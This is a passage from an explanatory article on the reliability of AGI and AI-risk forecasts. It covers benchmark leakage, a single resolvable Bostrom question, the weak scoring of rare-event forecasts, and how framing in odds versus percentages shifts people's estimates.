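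Developers also aim at benchmarks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that models often reach top scores on leading tests within two years of the tests' release, and that test questions leak into the training data. (Language models drafted most of that review, and its human authors checked it.) Someone who correctly predicts which test companies will try to beat next may understand companies well without knowing much about the future of AI.

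Another criticism in the review is that AGI forecasters have no resolved forecasts from which to learn how reliable they are. Tournament participants forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, would say by 2030 that AGI exists, so there will be one resolved forecast that year. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the five AI experts who answered gave it 9%.

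Bostrom's answer could be strong evidence against the doubters but only weak evidence for them. Suppose a reader starts out thinking the two groups are equally likely to have the right probability. If Bostrom says yes, her confidence in the superforecasters should fall from 50% to 10%, because the experts thought a yes was nine times as likely as the superforecasters did. If he says no, it should rise only to 52%, because both groups expected a no.

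### Why nobody can score a low risk estimate yet

Accuracy on short-term questions is even less useful for judging forecasts of catastrophe. When the institute sorted the tournament's participants by their accuracy on the resolved questions, it found almost no relationship between accuracy and estimates of long-term risk. The test was weak because it covered only 38 questions, many of them unrelated to AI. But it doesn't support dismissing either people who fear AI or people who don't as bad forecasters.

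Tournament participants who were good at predicting what others would say gave lower estimates of risk. This seemed to favor the doubters, but predicting other forecasters' answers is different from predicting whether AI will kill anyone. A commenter on the institute's announcement also pointed out that Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with an excellent record, puts AI risk higher than the average superforecaster does.

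Waiting won't settle the matter quickly either. Suppose again that a reader starts out undecided, this time between the skeptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20%. If humanity reaches 2100 without a catastrophe, the skeptics will have given that outcome a 99.88% chance and the concerned group 80%. That should raise the reader's confidence that the skeptics had the better estimate only from 50% to 56%. We can learn almost nothing from the few years since these forecasts, because the concerned group also expected humanity to survive them.

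A superforecaster's record is poor evidence of accuracy on rare events, because the usual scoring method barely penalizes errors about them. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% receives a penalty of 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.1% receives 0.000001. Someone could give every rare event a probability ten times too high or too low and still rank among the best forecasters in the world. Distinguishing 1% from 0.1% would take hundreds of questions. With 300 questions, about three events would happen if the 1% forecasts were right, and most likely none would if the 0.1% forecasts were right.

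People may not mean the numbers they give. When the institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. The version with odds included examples of rare events for comparison. Karger's team later removed the rarest examples, and several respondents chose the lowest number that was left. They may have meant only that the risk was very small. Experts and superforecasters are more used to probabilities and would probably be less affected, but the institute hadn't tested them when Karger discussed the problem in 2024.

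He thinks researchers can learn how to ask such questions by using rare events with known frequencies. In the interview he asked Rodriguez how likely an American was to die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about one in 300,000, she changed her answer to one in 70,000, close to the real figure of about one in 50,000. If examples like this make forecasts more accurate across many questions, the institute could use them to ask both sides about AI again. That could show how much of the gap between 0.12% and 20% comes from people being bad at small numbers, though it wouldn't show who is right about extinction.
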